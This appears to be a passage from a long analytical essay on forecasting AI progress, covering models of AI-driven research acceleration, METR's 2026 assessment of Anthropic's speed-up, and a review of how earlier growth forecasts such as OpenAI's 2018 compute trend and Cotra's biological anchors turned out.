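| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.5 months | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.4, doubling times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than three years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. They are more interested in "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or training compute. This acceleration could last for a while and then stop, because r may change.

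To estimate r, an analyst compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency tripled each year while effort doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If effort quadrupled instead, r would be about 0.8. Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. In one of their cases, image recognition, the computing power needed to run a leading system fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above one.

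That conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of software progress, which for language models range from 2x to 50x a year. The proxy is also flawed because developers gave their researchers more and more computing power over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to people in the calculation must have come from the extra experiments.

### What happens when experiments need chips

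Researchers have to test their ideas, and an AI that thinks of ideas a hundred times faster doesn't get a hundred times as many chips to test them on. A common way to represent this is

R = (research labour)^a × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, labour and experiments matter equally. If AI doubles the labour but the number of experiments stays the same, the amount of research rises by only 41% (a factor of 2^0.5). Growth then accelerates only if r × a is above 1, so r must be above 2 instead of 1. An r of 1.4 would be enough to start a runaway loop if labour were all that mattered, but it is well below the 2 needed here.

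Eth and Davidson think developers may be able to get around this objection. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. If the number of experiments rose in proportion to software efficiency, the condition would again be r above 1. That probably works for ideas researchers can test on small models, but it works less well for ideas whose value shows up only in very large training runs.

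Training time is their other obstacle. If every generation of models needs a four-month training run, the feedback loop can repeat only three times a year, however fast the research goes. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but each new generation would then be a smaller improvement.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a stricter view of bottlenecks. Under this rule, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to the speed-ups assumed in the AI 2027 scenario: 5x for a superhuman coder, 25x for a superhuman AI researcher, 250x for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000x for superintelligence in general. To reach 25x, no more than 4% of the original work can remain at its old speed. For 2,000x, the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

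People can reorganise research around whatever has become faster to do, so it isn't quite like a fixed job on a computer. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) uses Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If non-coding work had taken half their time and had been a strict bottleneck, their code output could at most have doubled. Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity, though colleagues at METR disagree. A commenter on the post described a less encouraging possibility, that staff test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

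Cunningham and colleagues put the general condition in measurable terms, calculating that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out. Because these gains compound, a 14-point rise in the best score over a year would make research 3.3 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with 7.1 times at the 15% threshold. They stress that both percentages are rough and that the actual figure has been rising.

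### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

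Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Some of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

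The data included models Anthropic had never released, which METR dated by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz points out that these models matter a lot, because someone who saw only the public ones could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had given lower estimates in its system cards, first of at least 1.5x and then of about 1.7x. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

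The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The old pace is also uncertain. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster.

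When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to forecasts of the whole industry. METR's time horizons suggest an even lower acceleration of about 1.2. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, compared with the 2.8 a year that METR had measured in January for models since 2023, though the two rates come from different sets of tasks.

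### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR describes the 80% as a subjective judgement with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, simply assigning 80% of the increase to AI would mean that AI had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

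In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they reported being about 12 times as fast at their own work with the best internal model. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and how fast individuals work is different from how fast a company produces better models.

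METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". The loop in the equation, where AI does all the research, therefore describes a later stage than the one METR observed. People still direct the research, and AI helps them do more of it.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose which redactions affected its conclusions, and listed them in a table. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

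The redactions particularly affect forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters would most like to examine this finding, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models as part of its assessment, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The published figures don't break the acceleration down by stage of training. They also come from tasks with clear answers, on benchmarks where the best models already score close to the maximum, so the acceleration may not carry over to open-ended work.

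### A jump, or a late change of method

As dprkay showed by redrawing METR's graph, a one-time jump with Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the published points. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, it is 1.69 times the old one.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos release, gives a reason to expect such a jump. Its author speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 calculations. That is roughly on the industry's long-run trend, but it could be above the trend for Anthropic's own models. If so, progress might slow again as compute returns to trend.

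METR's confidence about training compute is evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, and the internal models released to staff since Mythos make a lasting change of slope more plausible. dprkay accepts this, but he guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently become double.

A more serious challenge, about what caused the acceleration, comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024), which responds to METR's report by looking at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and this accounts for most of the industry's change of slope that year. Anthropic did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same reasoning training, applied on a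 large scale a year later.

This would explain why METR finds 1.9 for Anthropic but only 1.4 for everyone together. It also gives a different forecast, because if Anthropic sped up by changing its training method, its pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration was a factor other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

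The leader's pace can also raise the industry's growth rate without any company speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. Throughout, OpenAI grew 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total sped up simply because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The best ECI score similarly starts to rise faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

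### DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

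Six weeks later the message sounded quite different. In an interview quoted by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

These two statements can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab would slow down without help, so AI could contribute a great deal while the measured pace stays level. More frequent releases don't imply faster progress either, since a company can ship smaller improvements more often. But the October report is based on a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, so the report should count for more until DeepMind publishes a new one.

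DeepMind's result makes it hard to argue that writing most of a company's code with AI is enough to double its pace. If it were, DeepMind's index should have bent upwards as well. The result doesn't refute METR's, though, because the companies may use AI in different ways or be at different stages.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than 2x. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

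1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows as before, software has to supply all the extra speed. With both growing 5x a year, or 0.70 OOMs each, doubling the total from 1.40 to 2.80 requires software to supply 2.10, three times its old pace. Cotra's own range is 2.5x to 3x, which she widens to 2x to 3x because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x.
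3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Keeping the new pace going for several months takes still more labour, which brings her to about 10x.

The second step is very sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. For a software speed-up of 2.5x, the researchers would need to be only 3.7 times as fast if labour had a weight of 0.7, but 21 times as fast if it had a weight of 0.3. Cotra calls her 10x estimate very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible. She notes that it is close to the 12x from Anthropic's staff polls, but staff voted by emoji, so the polls can't add much support.

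She then extrapolates that if AI keeps improving, it should speed researchers up more and more. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". In a simple example (not her own model), a company now moves at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles again each time it completes what used to be a year's progress. The next such year of progress takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to twelve months.

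The result depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace. If it takes two old years instead of one, the series lasts 24 months. If the pace stays at 2, there is no series, and the company makes six old years of progress in three years. The extrapolation's key assumption is therefore that each gain in capability speeds up research by more than enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is the same condition on r, with experiments included.

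The assumption might fail because, as Cotra's own third step shows, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 2x. Her 10x also looks too small to meet the condition that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. If the researchers' speed rose from 1x to 10x over those 29 points, each point added about 8%, a little over half of the 15% threshold. Meeting the threshold would have taken a rise to 58x. This comparison is rough, because AECI and ECI points aren't the same and the latest points may have added more than the average. Still, anyone who accepts the 10x needs to explain why the next year should be different.

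The shape of the data doesn't clearly support compounding either. METR fitted a straight line to the scores since October 2025, whereas compounding would make them curve upwards. A year of noisy scores is too little to rule out a curve, but the forecast depends on one that nobody has yet measured.

Cost could also limit the speed-up. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that, by mid-August, the top tenth of its researchers by usage each used at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, he expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unsustainable. The computing power would have to come from the chips the company uses for experiments, training and customers.

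The extrapolation is still useful, and is best read as a calculation of what follows if r, after allowing for experiments, is well above one. Cotra calls it naive and makes it conditional on compounding, and the early stage of a runaway loop could look much like the past year at Anthropic.

### How the Forethought and AI Futures models treat the same assumption

Eth and Davidson's model for Forethought begins once AI can do all the work of AI research. The outcome then depends on r. Because they think r is probably above one, they conclude that AI could become dramatically more capable within months on a fixed stock of chips. They don't try to predict when AI will reach that starting point, and their result is of little use for forecasting the years before it.

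The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, tries to model those years as well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats coding and "research taste" (judgement about what experiments to run) as separate skills that AI automates at different times. Experiments still need computing power, so after full automation, progress keeps accelerating without more chips only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This condition corresponds to r > 1, but it depends on a skill that is much harder to measure than the number of researchers. METR's finding that models do badly at designing evaluations suggests taste may be lagging behind coding.

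The group's members say they base their forecasts partly on modelling and partly on intuition. Small changes to such a model can move its dates by years. METR's *Notes* include a version by Thomas Kwa with only eight parameters, which in February 2026 forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that near-full automation was at least plausible by the end of 2027.

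The pace METR measured doesn't show which model is right. AI 2027 assumed that software research would speed up by 1.05x to 1.6x once AI had mastered RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, and by 5x with a superhuman coder. Cotra's figure of 2x to 3x for software lies between these. Both models allow for a speed-up of that size before full automation, and they would differ from a forecast of steady progress mainly after that.

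### Three ways to enter acceleration in a forecast

A forecaster can leave acceleration out, add it once, or let it compound. The table shows the effect of each choice on the schedule from the end of 2026, in which the best ECI score rises 12 points in 2027 and 10 points in each of the next three years. Every 5 points counts as one doubling of the time horizon.

| Treatment | Multiplier on the yearly gain | Points gained by the end of 2030 | Growth in time horizon |
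|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42 | 340x |
| One-time step | 1.2 throughout | 50 | 1,100x |
| Compounding | 1.2 in 2027, then 20% higher each year | 67 | 10,500x |

The step is 1.2 rather than METR's 1.4 because the schedule's base rate already includes part of the speed-up. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year over a period that began in September 2024, and about half of that period falls after October 2025. If the pace became 1.4 times as fast halfway through, the average was 1.2 times the old pace, and the current pace is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.2, times the average. A forecast that starts from a rate measured before October 2025 should use the full 1.4. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to stay in the lead should use a larger step, since the frontier would then move at Anthropic's pace.

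The 20% in the last row is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. If the multiplier doubled every year instead, the score would rise 182 points by the end of 2030, more than seven times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A rise that large mostly indicates that the forecast has gone beyond the range where points on the scale are meaningful. It is better to report the date on which the loop becomes self-sustaining and end the projection there.

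For the industry as a whole, a one-time step is currently the best supported of the three. METR's figure with all developers included and the change in its time horizons are both above one, while the case for further rises rests on an argument about the future. Compounding is plausible enough to include, but as a separate scenario, because averaging it into the growth rate would give a number that fits neither outcome.

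Different evidence would favour each treatment:

- **None.** The best ECI score goes back to its earlier slope, other companies report steady trends as DeepMind did, and the next models in the Mythos family improve at the old rate. The past year would then look like a jump in model size.
- **One-time step.** Anthropic's scores keep rising in a straight line at the new slope, even as its staff report more and more help from AI. If DeepMind and others each speed up once after changing their training methods, nostalgebraist's explanation gains support.
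- **Compounding.** The slope rises from one half-year to the next at several companies, while training compute and staff grow no faster than before. The gain in research productivity per ECI point passes 15%, and AI begins to make important improvements to training without people directing it.

Fast compounding should be detectable soon. At Anthropic's current pace, AECI would rise about 29 points in a year. If the pace doubled steadily over that year, AECI would rise 42 points, and the 13-point difference should be visible even in noisy scores. If the pace grew by only 20%, AECI would rise 32 points. That 3-point difference would be hard to tell from noise, since dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what he takes to be different versions of the same model. It could therefore take several years to distinguish slow compounding from a one-time step.

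## How earlier growth assumptions turned out

Some earlier growth assumptions are now old enough to check. The five cases here run from 2018 to 2026. In each, the forecasters explained why they chose their rate, so readers can see which part of the reasoning failed.

### OpenAI's 2018 line for training compute

The best-known early growth rate comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute behind prominent AI systems. Between the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, training compute grew more than 300,000-fold, with a best-fit doubling time of 3.4 months. OpenAI called this roughly a factor of 10 each year, though a 3.4-month doubling time is closer to 11.5x.

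OpenAI saw several reasons why the trend could continue. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI never offered the trend as a ten-year forecast. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually, and it warned that no one could tell from past trends how long this one would last.

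Extending the line anyway gives impossibly high figures. AlphaGo Zero's training took about 1.5 × 10^23 calculations. Growth of 11.5x per year from there would have reached 2.5 × 10^31 by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used about 5 × 10^26, so the line would have been 50,000 times too high. A training run of the projected size would have needed more than 100 times the calculations that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year.

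A forecaster could have seen the problem in 2018 by working out the cost. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million and price-performance improved 1.35x per year, compute growth of 11.5x per year would require spending to grow 8.5x per year. Spending would then reach the world's whole hardware budget by early 2024. Within two months of OpenAI's post, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined what would follow if experiments kept growing at that pace.

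Growth in training compute almost stopped for a while. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had. Growth then resumed at about 5x per year, and the average from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 is 2.8x per year.

The problem with OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5x a year was the five-year period it covered. In those years, researchers went from training on a handful of chips to training on hundreds or more, a change that a field can make only once. The period also ended with a project on which DeepMind used far more computing power than other developers did at the time. When OpenAI later added data back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. Measurement error doesn't explain the problem, because OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of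 the trend line would only have changed the rate to about 9x.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the opposite error. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year. Her median estimate for when a developer could afford enough was about 2050.

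The projection depended on three growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares them with the rates implied by superforecasters' 2022 answers to similar questions (superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting competitions). The table shows both sets of rates as growth multiples, along with later measurements.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured |
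|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.32x | 1.18x | 1.35x to 1.49x |
| Spending on the largest run, from the mid-2020s | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.09x | 2.4x since 2016, 3.5x in Epoch AI's latest figure |
| Software progress | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.54x | About 3x, perhaps much more |

The questions weren't identical. The superforecasters gave retail chip prices, and their software figure covers only image classification.

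Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra came close on hardware prices and spending but went badly wrong on software. His verdict on spending is fair up to 2025. Cotra thought a $20 million run likely by the end of 2020 and expected a $1 billion run in 2025, or growth of roughly 2.4x per year. She supported the $1 billion figure partly with OpenAI's 2018 trend. That figure was somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimates the cost of GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at about $400 million. The slower growth rate she assumed after 2025 already looks too low.

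Her starting estimate of compute per dollar was also too low. In 2022 she noted that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, that big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and that developers were using about 50% of a chip's speed instead of the third she had assumed. Together, these corrections mean a dollar buys 6 to 13 times as much compute. At her own rate of 1.32x per year, that difference equals six to nine years of progress, so a forecaster should check the starting value as carefully as the rate.

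The software rate came mainly from OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x per year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress on general ability. But the same research had found much faster gains in translation and Go. In translation, the Transformer beat a design from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of 3.9x per year. In Go, the gain was 8x in one year. Later work found that software progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

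Alexander puts the gap that AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Treating each growth rate as constant from 2020 gives a rough idea of how much the software figure mattered:

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, with software at 1.3x | 2.4x | 32 | 2052 |
| The same, with software at 3x | 5.6x | 16 | 2036 |
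| Epoch AI's measured rates | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

Changing one number brings the date forward by 16 years. Alexander writes that forecasters had expected 3.6x growth per year, but Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.4x. At 3.6x, the gap would close in about 2042, a decade before her model's date. He also gives 3.6x for the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have copied that figure by mistake.

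He also credits faster growth with moving the forecast of a related model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, to about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, the 2025 report card by John Crox that he relied on, shows that faster growth explains only part of that shift. Replacing growth of 2.5x with about 12x moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also had to raise his estimate of how much AI research existing models could already do. He put this at 2.5% of tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and acknowledged that the estimate was hard to support with evidence.

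*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the method itself was flawed, not just one of its inputs, because Cotra's estimates of the compute required had no real connection to how AI would develop. One estimate counted the computation done by all animals during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The critic replies that the moderate estimates are suspect too, because the same process produced them.

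This dispute is about how much total growth such an AI requires, which nobody can check until one exists. We can already see that the assumed growth rates were too low, whatever the requirement turns out to be. The growth rate also affects how far an error in the requirement moves the forecast date. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by about five years at 2.4x growth a year, but by only two at 10.7x.

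### A 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026

Cotra made a much shorter-term forecast on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised this because progress might have sped up recently.

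Starting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, her three figures imply these doubling times:

- 15 hours: 8.3 months
- 24 hours: 5.8 months
- 40 hours: 4.4 months

She had put a 20% chance on a doubling time shorter than 4.4 months, but 4.4 months was already roughly the current pace. The previous August, ryan_greenblatt had calculated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, and two weeks after her forecast METR published a figure of 131 days for models since 2023.

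In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In a post subtitled *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She also suggested that growth might become faster than exponential, because people can split a month-long project into parts far more easily than a one-hour task. A model that can reliably do two-week tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any length.

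She was right that 24 hours was too low. In November the measured horizon was about 40 hours, a working week, which is the top of her original range. Her revision now looks too high, because at the pace METR reported in November, 40 hours would grow to only about 52 by the end of December.

The revision's growth rate was reasonable, since going from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December takes a doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly what METR later found. The 12-hour starting estimate was probably too high. A true value of six or seven hours, still inside METR's wide interval, would have grown to about 40 by November at the same rate. METR's change of tasks could also explain the gap. Either way, this illustrates ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. A forecaster who starts from the newest model should use the fitted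 line's value at that date or allow for the error in that one measurement.

### What forecasting panels expected

Panels offer a broader test than any individual. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI or other global risks. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

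| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' had 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. But four questions are a small sample, and the four failures aren't independent because they all stem from the same advance in language models.

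Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI, but the panel wasn't pessimistic about technology in general, because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

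Hadshar recorded the reasons forecasters gave for their slow AI growth rates. Many estimated the current cost of a large training run and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that recent growth couldn't last. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but actual spending had passed that by mid-2023. For chip prices, some forecasters used data so old that the future prices they predicted were higher than prices at the time of the forecast.

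Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical member, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The institute cautions that the algorithms benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. That advantage wouldn't carry over to AI, where a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

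The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039.

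Nobody can score those dates yet, but the same survey also asked about the 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert forecast implies a doubling every seven months, the long-run rate that METR had published a year earlier. METR's January rate for models since 2023 would have given nearly six hours by the end of 2026.

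The panel's longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of 29 to 39 months. Medians from separate questions need not fit on one curve, and some panellists may have doubted that METR could measure such horizons. But with a doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in 2027, so most experts were assuming a severe slowdown that no published measurement showed.

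### The slowdown forecast for 2026

Other forecasters gave an explicit reason to expect slower growth. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* observed that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, or growing 10x per year, and predicted that this wouldn't last. Its chart showed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but its text placed the full return in 2027.

The argument concerned reinforcement learning, which developers had begun using on a large scale in 2024. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to a model's total training compute if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Once its share is that large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as training compute overall, and the extra speed should disappear. The author thought developers had about a year before this happened.

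Some early evidence supported this. A commenter pointed out that 80% horizons had risen quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, but seemed to return to their older slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If they did, the very high 50% horizons of early 2026 might partly have been noise.

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues doesn't support the forecast. With the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, the reported pace was the same as at the start of the year. However, a doubling time fitted to many models says little about the last few months, and the level of the horizon is less decisive. Starting from five hours in November 2025, three paths give these horizons a year later:

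- no slowdown from 3.5-month doublings: about 52 hours
- a steady slowdown during 2026, reaching seven months in December: about 33 hours
- seven-month doublings all year: about 16 hours

The measured horizon of 40 hours rules out an immediate return to the old trend. It lies between the other two paths, but the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in any horizon measurement. A gradual slowdown could therefore have begun without showing up yet, and the forecast for 2027 is still unresolved.

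The limit on reinforcement learning may also be showing up in the models' weak results on tasks that call for judgement, which the horizon doesn't cover. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised by these results and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The argument was sound, since the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning can't rise above 100%. Its weakness was the date, because developers don't publish that share and outsiders couldn't tell whether there was room for one more tenfold increase or three. The author had also said that AI's help with research could cancel the slowdown, and METR found signs of such help at Anthropic. Someone who forecasts a limit should estimate how much room is left or, without an estimate, spread the probability of a slowdown over several dates.

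### Errors in both directions

The forecasts are easier to compare as growth rates or levels for the quantity each one concerned.

| Forecast | Assumed | What followed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, if extended | Training compute grows 11.5x per year | 2.8x to mid-2025 | Too fast |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software progress of 1.2x to 1.4x | About 3x or more | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 | Passed by mid-2023 | Too slow |
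| Fast scenario for 2025 | An 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Probably too fast |
| Slowdown argument, early 2026 | Seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 | About 3.6 months in November | Too slow so far |

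The fast scenario comes from ryan_greenblatt, who had found the case for very rapid progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. That case depended on developers greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and getting much larger training runs to work. Developers did both, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. A measured horizon above eight hours came about six months later than in the scenario.

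More of these forecasts were too slow than too fast, but they are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the count doesn't justify adding a standard correction to every forecast. Someone who had learned from OpenAI's 2018 trend to distrust fast growth would have forecast badly in 2020. Forecasters' opinions have also swung over much shorter periods. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2025 three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later, and in 2026 two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again.

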